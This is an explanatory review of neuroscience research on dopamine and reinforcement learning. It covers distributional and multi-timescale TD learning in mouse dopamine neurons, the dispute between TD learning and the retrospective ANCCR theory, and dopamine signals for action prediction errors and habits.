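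A neuron's reversal point is the drop size at which its firing changes from below its resting rate to above it, and this should equal the neuron's prediction. In standard TD learning, all the neurons should have the same reversal point. But in these mice, the lowest reversal point was between the two smallest drop sizes and the highest was between the two largest. A drop of 5 microliters made 13 of 40 neurons fire significantly more than at rest and 10 fire significantly less.

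The differences were consistent, since reversal points from one half of the trials predicted those from the other half (a correlation of 0.58). They also occurred within a single animal, as in the mouse with the most recorded neurons, where the 5-microliter drop excited 6 of 16 neurons and suppressed 5.

The researchers then estimated τ for each neuron by measuring how steeply its firing changed above and below its reversal point. The average was 0.48, so the neurons as a group were nearly balanced, but individual neurons differed. Those that amplified positive errors tended to have higher reversal points. This correlation is better evidence than the spread in reversal points alone, because neurons could differ in their predictions for many reasons, but under the algorithm the more optimistic neurons must be the ones that give more weight to positive errors.

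In a second experiment with five other mice, odors signaled a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of water. Under the standard theory, the response to the 50 percent odor should fall at the same point between the other two in every neuron. Instead, of 31 neurons, 10 had a response to the 50 percent odor that was significantly more like their response to the 90 percent odor, and 9 had one more like their response to the 10 percent odor. Chance would produce about 3 such neurons in total. The researchers had recorded most of the neurons on different days, so changes in a mouse's expectations could have caused the differences. But four neurons recorded simultaneously in one mouse also differed from each other.

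Nearby neurons that release the inhibitory chemical GABA showed a similar mix. Earlier work suggested that these cells supply the reward predictions that dopamine neurons use to compute their errors. In one mouse, 12 of 36 of these cells were consistently optimistic and 11 were consistently pessimistic.

Finally, Dabney and colleagues reconstructed the reward distribution from the responses of the 40 neurons. They treated each neuron's reversal point as the expectile specified by its estimated τ, and had a computer search for the distribution that best fitted all the expectiles. The result had several peaks, much like the real distribution of drop sizes. The same procedure did not recover the peaks from a simulation of standard TD learning. However, the analysis pooled neurons from all six mice, so it does not show that any one mouse's dopamine neurons encoded the whole distribution.

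### Other explanations of the spread

Simple noise cannot explain reversal points that stay the same from one half of the data to the other, but Dabney and colleagues were surprised to find that a slightly more complicated model could. They simulated neurons that all shared one prediction but had different built-in offsets, responses that leveled off for large errors, and some noise. The usual analysis wrongly showed reliable differences in these neurons' reversal points. The correlation between reversal points and τ rules this model out, because it was negative in the simulation and positive in the mice.

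The correlation could be an artifact of the straight lines the researchers fitted to the neurons' responses. If the true responses flatten out as rewards grow, neurons with high reversal points will appear to amplify positive errors even when they don't. But only 6 of 79 tests favored such flattening, and a correlation of 0.41 remained when the researchers fitted a curve instead.

Deciding which part of the response to count is harder. Eshel and colleagues had measured firing over the first 600 milliseconds after the water arrived, and one shared response function explained 80 percent of the variation. Dabney and colleagues left out the first 200 milliseconds, when the neurons fired a burst whatever the size of the drop, and the shared function then explained only 40 percent. They had good reason to leave out the early burst, because it hides the negative errors. But the evidence for a distributional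 code therefore comes mainly from the later part of the response, and the recordings do not show whether the striatum treats the two parts differently.

*Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* accepts the spread but proposes a different origin for it. Unequal weights would arise because each neuron scales its responses to rewards slightly differently. This would explain why τ varies across neurons, which Dabney and colleagues left open. The proposal is compatible with a distributional code, although the code might then have begun as a side effect of this scaling.

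*Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* links the spread to where the neurons send their fibers. In its simulations, based on recorded neurons, the groups that supply some parts of the striatum learned fairly accurate values, while those that supply other parts consistently underestimated rewards. Some of the spread may therefore come from groups of neurons with different functions.

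The pattern extends beyond dopamine neurons. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports optimistic and pessimistic neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region toward the front of the brain. A neuron's reversal point with one set of cues predicted its reversal point with a second set, so the neurons were not simply responding to how particular cues looked.

### Two cell types in the striatum

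If dopamine neurons teach a distribution of rewards, the striatum should store one. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*. Lowet (2023) had already reported, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning in the Mammalian Brain*, that odors predicting the same distribution of rewards produced more similar activity than odors predicting the same average reward but a different spread. This difference would not be expected if the brain stored only averages.

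The striatum's D1 and D2 neurons appear to divide the work. According to Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding*, D1 neurons represent the better part of the reward distribution and D2 neurons the worse part. (Their own proposal, which they have tested only in simulations, is that depression silences the optimistic dopamine neurons.)

The example of 0 or 10 suggests how the division could arise. D1 neurons learn mostly from positive errors and D2 neurons mostly from negative ones, so D1 neurons would behave like the unit with τ = 0.8 and D2 neurons like the unit with τ = 0.2. This fits Campbell and colleagues' finding that extra dopamine strengthened the odor responses of D1 neurons but not D2 neurons.

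*Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* describes two possible versions of this scheme. In one, the brain adds the D1 and D2 predictions and computes a single error, which teaches both types. In the other, each type has its own error. With a single error, the striatum could learn something about the distribution even if every dopamine neuron carried the same signal. Dabney and colleagues had considered this possibility but pointed out that it would not produce the correlation they found between reversal points and τ. They thought both mechanisms might operate together.

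### Many time horizons

Dopamine neurons also seem to differ in how steeply they discount future rewards. Standard TD learning has one discount factor, γ, so it can assign the same value to a small reward that comes soon and a large one that comes late. With γ = 0.5 per second, 2 drops after one second and 8 drops after three seconds both have a value of 1. A unit with γ = 0.9 gives them values of 1.8 and about 5.8. The values from the two units together can therefore distinguish which reward is coming.

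Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, looked for such differences in mice. Masset (2023), in *Multi-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in the Brain*, had reported that dopamine neurons have a range of discount factors, and that a neuron's discount factors in two tasks were correlated, so the discount factor seems to be a lasting property of the cell. The range also helps explain why dopamine ramps differ from neuron to neuron. If discount factors vary this much, a single figure for a group of cells, such as the one Campbell and colleagues estimated from the circuit, only summarizes the cells' different values.

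Masset told Harvard MCB that researchers had thought this variability was noise. The discount factors may also vary by location. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that in rats, dopamine signals in different parts of the striatum discount future rewards at different rates.

*A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025), a companion study by Margarida Sousa and colleagues published in the same journal on the same day, examined the size and delay of rewards together. According to Particle.news' *Dopamine Neurons Chart Two-Dimensional Reward Maps and Multi-Timescale Learning*, some neurons were sensitive mainly to when a reward would come, some mainly to how large it would be, and many to both. Within 450 milliseconds of a cue, the neurons as a group carried a map of likely reward sizes and times, whereas a standard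 TD learner compresses this information into one number.

It is much less clear that engineering came first for time horizons. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) had already proposed a model of the brain made of many small learners, each with its own discount factor, to explain why animals discount steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. Averaging two learners with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 gives this pattern, because a reward loses 30 percent of its value in the first second of delay but only 12 percent of what remains in the sixth. Zeb Kurth-Nelson later helped lead the 2020 study of reversal points.

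### How separate were the two fields?

Distributional learning is a clearer example of engineering preceding neuroscience than the 1997 match, in which both the algorithm and the recordings had roots in conditioning experiments. Bellemare and colleagues argued for it using probability theory and Atari scores. As far as the published record shows, they were not influenced by the mouse recordings, which Eshel and colleagues had used to argue that dopamine neurons are alike.

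But the engineers added distributions to TD learning, which came partly from research on animals. Neuroscientists also already had part of the idea. In 2016, a year before C51, John Mikhael and Rafal Bogacz published a model in which D1 and D2 neurons learn how variable rewards are by responding differently to positive and negative errors. The model used much the same asymmetry, though it did not learn a full distribution.

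The algorithm that matched the mouse data was one of several distributional algorithms. C51, which started this line of work, assigns probabilities to fixed returns and has no optimistic or pessimistic units. Dabney and colleagues compared the brain with an expectile-based relative of QR-DQN, which they chose partly because it was more plausible for neurons. Having several algorithms to choose from made it easier to find some resemblance, but choosing this one did not guarantee that reversal points would correlate with τ.

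In *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (2020), Will Dabney and Kurth-Nelson explain that they looked for distributional learning in the brain because it worked so well in machines. Other researchers had already seen the variation among dopamine neurons but had mostly treated it as incidental or as measurement error. One early study of reward probability mentioned it only in a footnote. The 2020 team used the algorithm to decide what to measure, so their study tested a hypothesis rather than making an independent discovery.

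The papers also share many authors. Dabney and Rémi Munos co-wrote both 2017 papers and the mouse study. Uchida worked on the original recordings, the 2020 reanalysis, and the studies led by Lowet and Masset. The results have therefore had fewer independent checks than the number of papers suggests, though this doesn't make them wrong.

Dabney and Kurth-Nelson write that the discovery "validates distributional reinforcement learning" as a direction for AI, because the brain already uses it. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, still describes it as a hypothesis that the brain represents a distribution. That seems the better description, because the 2020 data show that dopamine neurons carry different predictions but not that mice learn from the differences. Dabney and colleagues proposed testing this directly by using light to activate only the optimistic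 or only the pessimistic neurons, then seeing whether the animal's expectations and willingness to take risks change accordingly.

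## The retrospective account of dopamine learning and the dispute over it

Distributional learning changes what animals learn from dopamine errors but keeps the TD error. A group led by Vijay Namboodiri at the University of California, San Francisco, wants to replace it. In the group's theory, dopamine marks an event as important enough for an animal to look back for its cause. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, call this model "adjusted net contingency for causal relations", or ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"). They tested it in the nucleus accumbens because the evidence for TD errors is strongest there. If they are right, this region may have no TD error.

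### Looking back from a reward

A TD learner predicts how much reward will follow a cue, while an ANCCR learner waits for a reward and then identifies which cues preceded it more often than chance. Because cues are common and rewards are rare, looking back from rewards could require much less computation.

The first step is a memory trace. Each time a cue occurs, its trace goes up by 1 and then fades. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, set the time constant of this fading to 0.2 times the average interval between rewards. Suppose a tone sounds every 60 seconds and sugar water follows it 3 seconds later. The time constant is then 12 seconds, and when the sugar arrives the tone's trace is

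e^(−3/12) = 0.78

The trace averages 12/60 = 0.2 over the whole session. The difference between its average at rewards and this session average, 0.58, is the backward (or retrospective) contingency. If the tone were unrelated to the sugar, the trace would also average 0.2 at rewards, and the contingency would be 0.

The animal has to learn both averages. It corrects each one by a fraction α of the gap between the current trace E and the stored average M:

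M ← M + α(E − M)

It updates the average at rewards only when a reward arrives, and the baseline average all the time.

The animal also needs a forward prediction, because it has to decide what to do when it hears the tone. ANCCR gets one from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the share of rewards that follow the cue by the number of rewards per cue. Simple counts show how this works:

| Ten cues and … | Share of rewards that follow the cue | Rewards per cue | Chance that reward follows the cue |
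|---|---|---|---|
| a reward after every cue | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| a reward after one cue | 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| a reward after every cue, plus ten unannounced rewards | 50% | 2 | 100% |

The model then takes a weighted average of the backward and forward contingencies. In the tone example, both are 0.58 because there is one reward per tone. Once the average passes a threshold, the animal treats the tone as a cause of sugar and begins to learn what causes the tone. The last step adjusts for other cues that could explain the same reward, and dopamine signals the adjusted value. In simulations, ANCCR reproduces blocking, the shift of the dopamine response from reward to cue, and the pause when an expected reward does not come. Jeong and colleagues concluded that earlier experiments had not distinguished between the two theories.

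ANCCR does not need the separate state for every moment that the 1990s models assumed. If any of ten cues might predict a reward within the next minute, a TD learner that divides time into steps of a fifth of a second stores 3,000 values. An ANCCR learner stores contingencies for pairs of events, and ten cues and a reward make 121 pairs. Namboodiri argues in The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* that no animal could keep track of the time since every potential cue.

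But ANCCR saves the most when compared with the most wasteful kind of TD model, and the number of event pairs grows with the square of the number of events. ANCCR also has its own timing requirements. The animal must know roughly how far apart rewards are before it can set how fast its memory fades, and Jeong and colleagues simply assume that it does. The animal learns the delay between tone and sugar separately, after it has learned that they go together.

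### Eleven tests

Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine release in mice with a fluorescent sensor. They chose experiments in which the two theories make different predictions, and the results of all eleven agreed with ANCCR.

| Test | Prediction of standard TD models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unannounced sugar, many times | Response to sugar falls slightly | It rose |
| 2. Longer wait since the last sugar | Smaller response | Larger response |
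| 3. A tone comes to predict sugar | Response to the tone and licking develop together | Response to the tone came well before licking |
| 4. Delay from tone to sugar goes from 3 to 9 seconds | Smaller response to the tone | No significant change |
| 5. Same change of delay | Dip at the old time | No dip |
| 6. Sugar stops following the tone | Response to the tone disappears along with licking | Response outlasted licking |
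| 7. Extra sugar between tones | No change in the response to the tone | It fell, faster than in test 6 |
| 8. A second tone sounds before the first tone's sugar arrives | Dip at the second tone | Smaller but positive response |
| 9. Timing of dopamine during learning | Response moves gradually back from sugar to tone | No such movement |
| 10. Two tones in a row, then sugar | Response to the later tone grows first | Both grew together at first |
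| 11. Dopamine neurons silenced from the second tone until the sugar | Mice do not learn | Every mouse learned, with a positive response to the first tone |

The first test used eight mice with no experience of any laboratory task. They received 100 drops of sugar water per session, at random intervals averaging 12 seconds. In a TD model, the first drop is a complete surprise, so a drop worth 1 gives an error of 1. As the mice learn that sugar often comes in this place, the error falls a little below 1.

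ANCCR compares the average memory trace of sugar when a drop arrives, including that drop, with the average baseline trace. A mouse that has never had sugar starts with both averages at 0. If each drop moves them a tenth of the way to their final levels, the difference between them is about 0.1 after one drop, 0.65 after ten and almost 1 after fifty.

Dopamine responses rose in all eight mice. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, which suggests they didn't need time to learn that sugar is good. A TD modeler could still explain the rise by supposing that they gradually learned to recognize the first sign of a delivery, such as a sound or smell, which would then work as a cue. In that case, the rise should come at this first sign, and the response to the taste should shrink.

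Test 4 is also hard for TD learning to explain. With γ = 0.9 per second, a reward of 1 is worth 0.73 when it is 3 seconds away and 0.39 when it is 9 seconds away, so the response to the tone should have dropped by almost half. The mice did learn the new delay, since the timing of their licking changed.

Some of the other tests are weaker. Test 3 assumes that licking directly follows value, but TD learning does not specify what drives such behavior, as Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*. If mice lick only once the value passes some threshold, dopamine should come first in a TD model too. Test 7 counts only against TD models that ignore the time between trials. Test 9 conflicts with the gradual backward shift that Amo and colleagues had reported earlier in 2022.

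### Replies from the TD side

Joe Paton, a neuroscientist at the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon, told The Transmitter that his group had run the same tests and could explain most of the data with prediction errors. He argued that Jeong and colleagues had falsified at most one "model instance", not the whole class. Namboodiri called this a fair point but replied that an animal can't use one algorithm for one paper and a different one for the next. He said that no single TD model captures all the known results.

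In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) argued that the theory is still useful once it accounts for dopamine ramps and how prediction errors generalize. Gershman told The Transmitter that he would drop the theory immediately if the evidence against it were good enough.

Other critics challenged ANCCR itself. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, a commentary by a leader of the teleport experiment, says that ANCCR does not produce the brief dopamine burst at the moment of the teleport. Jeong and colleagues had claimed that it does, but the commentary reports that the output of their code does not match the recordings. It adds that ANCCR needs rather arbitrary assumptions to explain why dopamine dips further when an omitted reward had a 90 percent chance of arriving than when it had a 10 percent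 chance.

### Extra rewards with and without warning

The most direct challenge came from Uchida's laboratory. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained mice with an odor, A, that was followed by water 75 percent of the time. They then gave some mice extra water between these trials without warning, and gave others the same amount of extra water but always after a new odor, C.

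A common definition of contingency is the chance of a reward with the cue minus the chance without it. This difference was 0.75 in training and fell to 0.25 in both groups. The backward measure is also the same in both groups, since half of the water followed odor A in each. ANCCR therefore predicts about the same drop in dopamine at odor A for both.

Mice that got unannounced water licked less in response to odor A, and their dopamine response to it fell sharply. Mice that got the water after odor C licked as much as before, and their dopamine response to odor A fell much less. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of settings for ANCCR, and none reproduced this pattern.

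TD learning can explain this result if the time between trials has a value of its own. If the value is 0.1 just before odor A and 0.6 once the odor appears, the error is 0.5. Unannounced water can arrive at any moment, so it might raise the value of the interval to 0.3 and cut the error to 0.3. Water that comes only after odor C is always at least a few seconds away during the interval, so it raises the interval's value less and reduces the error less.

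But the result depends on how the model represents the interval. A TD model with no states between trials predicts no change in either group, while one that times the interval perfectly predicts a drop in both. A model that treats the interval as a single unchanging state gives the right pattern, but only with steeper discounting than other experiments suggest.

The version that worked best has two states, one for early in the interval and one for when a new trial is about to start. The mouse cannot see which state it is in, but becomes more confident over time that a trial is coming. The licking of mice in the unannounced-water group supports this, since they stopped after an odor that meant no water and then gradually started again. The evidence is modest (p = 0.04 for the return of licking in 11 mice, and p = 0.057 for a predicted link between licking and dopamine in 8).

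The researchers chose those two states by hand. To test whether a learner could find them on its own, they used TD errors to train small neural networks on only the sequence of odors and water. The networks reproduced the dopamine results and developed internal activity much like the two states. This answers Namboodiri better than another hand-built model would. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in the same issue, described the study as reaffirming the TD account against its recent challengers.

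### The time between rewards

Namboodiri's group had meanwhile found a regularity that TD learning does not predict. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained mice to expect sugar one second after a short tone. Mice with one minute between trials took 94 trials to start licking at the tone, while mice with ten minutes between trials took 8.8. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

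Mice with ten times the spacing between trials learned in a tenth as many trials, so both groups needed about an hour and a half of training. Mice trained at intervals of 30 seconds and 5 minutes fitted the same rule, learning in 176 and 16.7 trials respectively. With an hour between trials, mice needed 3.6 trials to learn, more than the 1.3 the rule predicted.

Tests on further groups of mice ruled out simpler explanations. Mice given only six trials a day, a minute apart, still learned slowly, even if they then stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes. Playing other tones during the ten-minute intervals did not slow learning, and giving chocolate milk without a cue slowed it only slightly. Learning speed therefore seems to depend mainly on the interval between rewards of the same kind.

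The most surprising result came from mice that had a minute between trials but got sugar after only half of the tones. They needed 45 rewards to learn, which is close to the 44 or so expected if the interval between rewards mattered, rather than the 91 or so expected if the interval between tones did.

ANCCR explains this through Bayes' rule. The backward association changes only at rewards, while the rates of cues and rewards change continuously. Combining the association with these rates makes sense only if they all cover the same stretch of the past, so each reward must change the association more when rewards are rarer. If the learning rate is 0.01 for rewards a minute apart, Floeder and colleagues' formula gives 0.096 for rewards ten minutes apart and 0.45 for rewards an hour apart. The learning rate is nearly proportional to the interval at first and then levels off, and the one-hour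 group departed from the rule in the same direction.

Standard TD learning treats the learning rate as a free parameter. Burke and colleagues fitted several models and scored them, with lower scores being better. ANCCR scored 347 and an ordinary TD model scored 446. A TD model with ANCCR's learning-rate rule scored 353, although it still learned too slowly at long intervals and did not match the final dopamine responses. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about how much animals learn from each reward than about whether dopamine carries δ.

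*Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* offers a third approach, which compares the rate of reward during a cue with the overall rate of reward and doesn't require trials or states. Burke and colleagues object that information-based theories would predict the result with half the rewards only if rewards trigger the learning.

Burke and colleagues also tested TD learning more directly. In a TD model, the burst at the cue and the dip at a missing reward should develop together. In the group with half the rewards, the burst emerged after 25 missed rewards, but the dip emerged only after 107. A TD model that learned the timing of the reward separately could allow for this difference, but they note that such a model would not fit the gradual backward shift.

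### Erasing a memory

In January 2026 the group replied to Qian and colleagues in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026), suggesting that the mice treated odors A and C as partly the same cue. Water after odor C would then help preserve the association with odor A, while unannounced water would weaken it. The group also points out that Qian's mice learned about odor C unusually fast. The explanation is plausible, but it adds an assumption to ANCCR to explain a result that the original model predicted incorrectly.

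Their new experiments are more persuasive. Animals that stop responding to a cue because no reward follows it usually relearn quickly once the rewards return, so the old memory must survive. ANCCR explains this because the backward association can't change without rewards. Giving rewards without the cue should erase it.

The mice learned that two tones, A and B, each brought sugar half the time. One group then heard only tone A, without sugar, until they stopped licking in response. A second group also heard tone A without sugar, but these trials were mixed with B trials that still sometimes brought sugar. When both tones began to bring sugar again, the first group relearned tone A within a few trials. The second group took as long as it had to learn tone A originally, and 40 percent of its mice never relearned it. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons for five seconds after each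 of B's rewards, the memory of tone A survived.

A TD theorist could say that the first group inferred it was in a new situation and kept its old memory, while the second group thought it was still in the old situation and unlearned the memory. To test this explanation, the researchers trained a third group with tone A alone for five days and then with tone B and its rewards on later days. If the explanation were right, the memory of A should already have been safe. Instead, rewards that came more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to A slowed its relearning. An ordinary TD update changes the values of recent states, so it can't easily change the value of a cue that has been absent for days.

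The neural-network model that Qian and colleagues used also failed to reproduce the difference between the first two groups. All of these experiments come from Namboodiri's laboratory and its collaborators.

### Can TD learning fit anything?

Namboodiri told The Transmitter that the prediction-error theory "could literally fit everything". This is true in a simple mathematical sense. With γ = 1 and no reward, the error is V(next) − V(current), so a modeler who is free to choose the values can fit any recording. For example, if dopamine goes 0.2, 0.5, −0.3 over three steps, the values 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 fit it perfectly.

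But a TD learner must learn its values from the rewards the animal actually received, and learning should remove any error that stays the same every time the animal is in a given state. Modelers can still choose the states, and Jeong and colleagues wrote in 2022 that unlimited freedom in this choice leaves TD models "currently unfalsifiable".

In practice, experiments do rule out TD models. Qian and colleagues rejected several, including one with an imprecise clock. The teleport experiment tested whether dopamine follows changes in value, and that test did not depend much on the details of the states. Namboodiri's objection therefore applies to modelers who choose new states after seeing each new set of results, but not to those who fix the states in advance or have a network learn them. One such network has now matched the results of one experiment and failed to match those of the next.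 This is a real test, provided that the network's supporters do not simply swap it for another.

ANCCR is also flexible. It has 12 adjustable parameters, and its defenders have already added generalization between cues. Floeder and colleagues used it to predict that dopamine ramps would appear only when trials came close together, and the prediction held. But they concede that other models could fit the same ramps if their discounting were suitably changed.

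Further experiments could challenge either account. The two explanations of Qian's experiment would make different predictions if a flash of light, which mice are unlikely to confuse with an odor, announced the extra water. ANCCR should predict that the response to odor A falls as much as it does with unannounced water, while the TD model still predicts a smaller drop. Qian and colleagues also predict that the response to odor A will fall further if odor C comes closer to its water. If independent laboratories confirm that rewards can erase the memory of an absent cue, a TD account would need some way to revise old values, such as replaying past experiences.

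### What the two models share

The rule that updates M in ANCCR has the same form as the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Jeong and colleagues say their theory includes prediction errors of this kind, about the rates of events. TD learning and ANCCR both subtract a baseline, which is the value just before the cue in TD learning and the average memory trace in ANCCR. TD methods with λ above 0 also look back, using fading traces to assign credit to earlier events. Qian and colleagues add that when a learner can observe everything relevant, the average TD error after an action measures how much difference the action made, which is one definition of a causal effect.

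A TD learner stores expected reward and can revise it at every moment, even before any reward arrives. An ANCCR learner instead stores a record of which events came before which, and revises that record when something important happens. In TD learning, dopamine carries the correction itself, while in ANCCR it controls whether the animal learns about an event's causes.

Campbell and colleagues found that dopamine neurons subtract earlier input from later input. The circuit that does this has no obvious role in ANCCR, while TD learning does not naturally explain the effect of the time between rewards. A brain could contain both processes. If only ANCCR is right, engineers and evolution would still both have arrived at error correction, but only engineers would have arrived at the comparison of successive predictions that distinguishes TD learning.

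## Dopamine signals about actions and sensory events rather than reward

TD learning and ANCCR differ on what dopamine does with information about reward, but both theories start from rewards. Other experimenters have recorded dopamine signals that depend on which way a mouse turns, or on whether a drink tastes of grape or punch when an animal likes both equally. A theory in which dopamine tracks only the amount of reward cannot account for these signals.

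### Habits without values

Thorndike's law of effect concerns actions that bring satisfaction. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* notes that he also proposed a "law of exercise", under which people tend to repeat past actions whether or not a reward followed. In 2019 Kevin Miller and colleagues built a theory of habits on much the same idea. In their theory, an animal that has often gone left on hearing a sound will tend to go left again simply because it has done so before, without needing a stored value for going left.

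Bogacz (2020), in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, gave dopamine a part in this theory. In Bogacz's model, a goal-directed system chooses actions for the reward they should bring, and a habit system learns to copy its choices. Each system has its own dopamine neurons. Those of the goal-directed system signal reward prediction errors, while those of the habit system signal the difference between the chosen action and the habitual one. This difference is an action prediction error. The rules compare as follows:

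TD learning: δ = r + γV(next) − V(current), then V(current) ← V(current) + αδ

Habit learning: δₐ = a − A, then A ← A + αδₐ

A is the strength of the habit of taking an action in a given situation, and a is 1 if the animal takes that action and 0 if it does not. Suppose a mouse's habit of going left at a high tone has a strength of 0.6, and α is 0.1. If the mouse goes left, the error is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the habit grows to 0.64, so the error the next time it goes left will be 0.36. If the mouse goes right instead, the error for going left is −0.6 and the habit shrinks to 0.54. These errors and updates are the same whether or not the mouse finds water.

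The habit rule is the Widrow–Hoff rule, with the animal's own action as the correct answer. It has no term for the next situation, so it is not a temporal-difference rule. Engineers use a similar method, called imitation learning, to train programs to copy recorded actions, although those actions are usually someone else's.

There is some evidence that people form habits like this. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied how often people made a response independently of how much it was worth. Responses that people made more often became stronger habits, and habit strength had little relation to the usual value-based measures.

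### Action prediction errors in the tail of the striatum

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for the habit signal in the tail of the striatum, its rear part, which receives input from the brain's hearing areas. A mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard a half-second burst of overlapping tones. If most were low, it could get water at a port on one side, and if most were high, at the port on the other. Mice learned more slowly and never performed as well if the researchers had first destroyed the tail of the striatum or the dopamine neurons that supply it.

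The researchers measured dopamine in the tail and in the ventral (lower) striatum, where reward prediction errors are easiest to find. In the tail, dopamine rose when the mouse moved toward the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. The two regions then changed in different ways:

| Change | Tail, as the mouse moves | Ventral striatum |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse learns the task | Response shrinks | Response to the sound grows |
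| The mouse repeats its last choice for that sound | Smaller | Larger |
| White noise replaces the familiar sound | Larger | Smaller |
| The water is three times the usual amount, or missing | No significant change | Changes like a reward prediction error |
| One port starts giving three times as much water | No significant change | Changes with the expected reward |

An action prediction error should produce the results in the upper three rows, because the movement is more surprising when the mouse is new to the task, has just chosen differently or hears an unfamiliar sound. The lower two rows show that the signal in the tail did not depend on reward. It was not a response to sound either, since it stayed the same when the researchers left out the tones and did not appear when they played tones to mice wandering around the box. Changes in the mice's speed and turning angle as they became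 skilled did not account for the shrinking response.

The researchers excluded eight mice because their recordings, supposedly from the tail, showed responses to reward. They checked the fiber placement in six of these mice under a microscope and found that all six fibers had missed the tail, so the exclusions were probably right. But excluding mice for responding to reward makes the lack of reward responses in the remaining mice weaker evidence. The changes with learning and with unfamiliar sounds are better evidence because they ran in opposite directions in the two regions.

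To test whether the signal drives learning, the researchers used light to release dopamine in the tail, on one side of the brain, whenever the tones called for a movement to the opposite side. Over a session, the mice became biased toward that movement. The light did not trigger the movement directly, because mice were no more likely to make it on trials with light than on trials without. Releasing dopamine in the tail when the mouse reached the side port did not produce this bias, and mice did not seek out or avoid places where they received the stimulation. Natural variation in the signal also suggested a role in learning, since a mouse was more likely to repeat its choice and follow a similar path after a larger dopamine response in the tail.

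In the researchers' simulations, a habit system that only repeated past choices kept choosing at random when it worked alone, because its past choices had been random. A reward-based system learned the task alone, and the two together learned faster. The habit system could help only once the reward-based system had begun to choose consistently. The results in mice fit this pattern. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training and began to have a consistent effect once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65 percent of the time.

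The action prediction error therefore adds a second teaching signal to the TD account, and depends on the reward-based one to identify actions worth repeating. A habit that ignores reward can preserve what worked through a run of bad luck. Greenstreet and colleagues note that monkeys retain associations in the corresponding part of their brains for more than 100 days without reward.

They also suggest that all movement-related dopamine in the striatum may carry action prediction errors, which goes well beyond their data. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* reports that dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region long associated with habits, most resembled errors in predicting the value of an action, and dipped when a reward was missing. Greenstreet and colleagues also found responses to threats in the tail of the striatum in the same mice,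 and other laboratories have proposed that dopamine in the tail signals errors in predicting threats. Different dopamine neurons may carry the action and threat signals.

### Learning from someone else's actions

In *Action-modulated midbrain dopamine activity arises from distributed control policies*, Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar (2022) explained dopamine signals about movement differently. The basal ganglia share control of the body with other regions, such as the motor cortex and the cerebellum. In the actor–critic scheme, the actor learns from the TD error as if it had chosen the action itself. If another region is skillfully controlling the action, good results soon become expected, the error falls to zero, and the actor stops learning.

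Engineers call learning from actions that another policy chose "off-policy" learning, and Watkins's Q-learning can do it. Its separate values for each action become impractical, however, if an action can be any amount of force. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar borrowed a shortcut from engineers, which assumes that an action is worth less the further it is from the actor's usual action μ:

Q(state, a) = V(state) − (a − μ)²/σ²

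The constant σ sets how quickly the value drops. The best action in the next state is the usual one there, so its value is just V(next). Putting these values into the Q-learning error gives

error = r + γV(next) − V(current) + (a − μ)²/σ²

This is the ordinary TD error plus a term for "action surprise". Suppose the actor would normally push with a force of 2, the value of the state is 5, and σ is 1. The motor cortex takes over and pushes with a force of 3. The actor's estimate of that push's value is 5 − 1 = 4. If the push turns out to be worth 5, as a normal push would be, the TD error is 0 but the full error is 1, because the push was worth 1 more than the actor's estimate. The actor then shifts toward pushing harder.

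In simulations of steering toward a target and reaching with a two-jointed arm, learners with the extra term did better than those with only the TD error when they shared control with another controller. Learners with only the TD error could not learn when the other controller made every movement. The model also explains why movement-related dopamine declines with practice, as the actor's usual action comes to match what the body does.

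In Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar's model, action signals generalize the TD error rather than being separate from it, and the algorithm comes almost unchanged from engineering. The recordings from the tail of the striatum support only part of the model, because they showed the action term without the reward term. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar allow separate neurons to carry the two terms, but only if both kinds release dopamine in the same places. They also show that extra action surprise makes the actor imitate the other controller, which is close to what the habit rule does.

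### Dopamine as a learning rate

In both of these theories, dopamine still carries an error. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) argues that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens sets how much the animal learns from an error that comes from elsewhere. The theory uses direct policy learning, in which a learner adjusts how it acts according to how well it performed, without first learning the value of each situation. Engineers have used such methods for decades. One of them, Ronald Williams's 1992 REINFORCE algorithm, is the basis for Coddington and colleagues' model.

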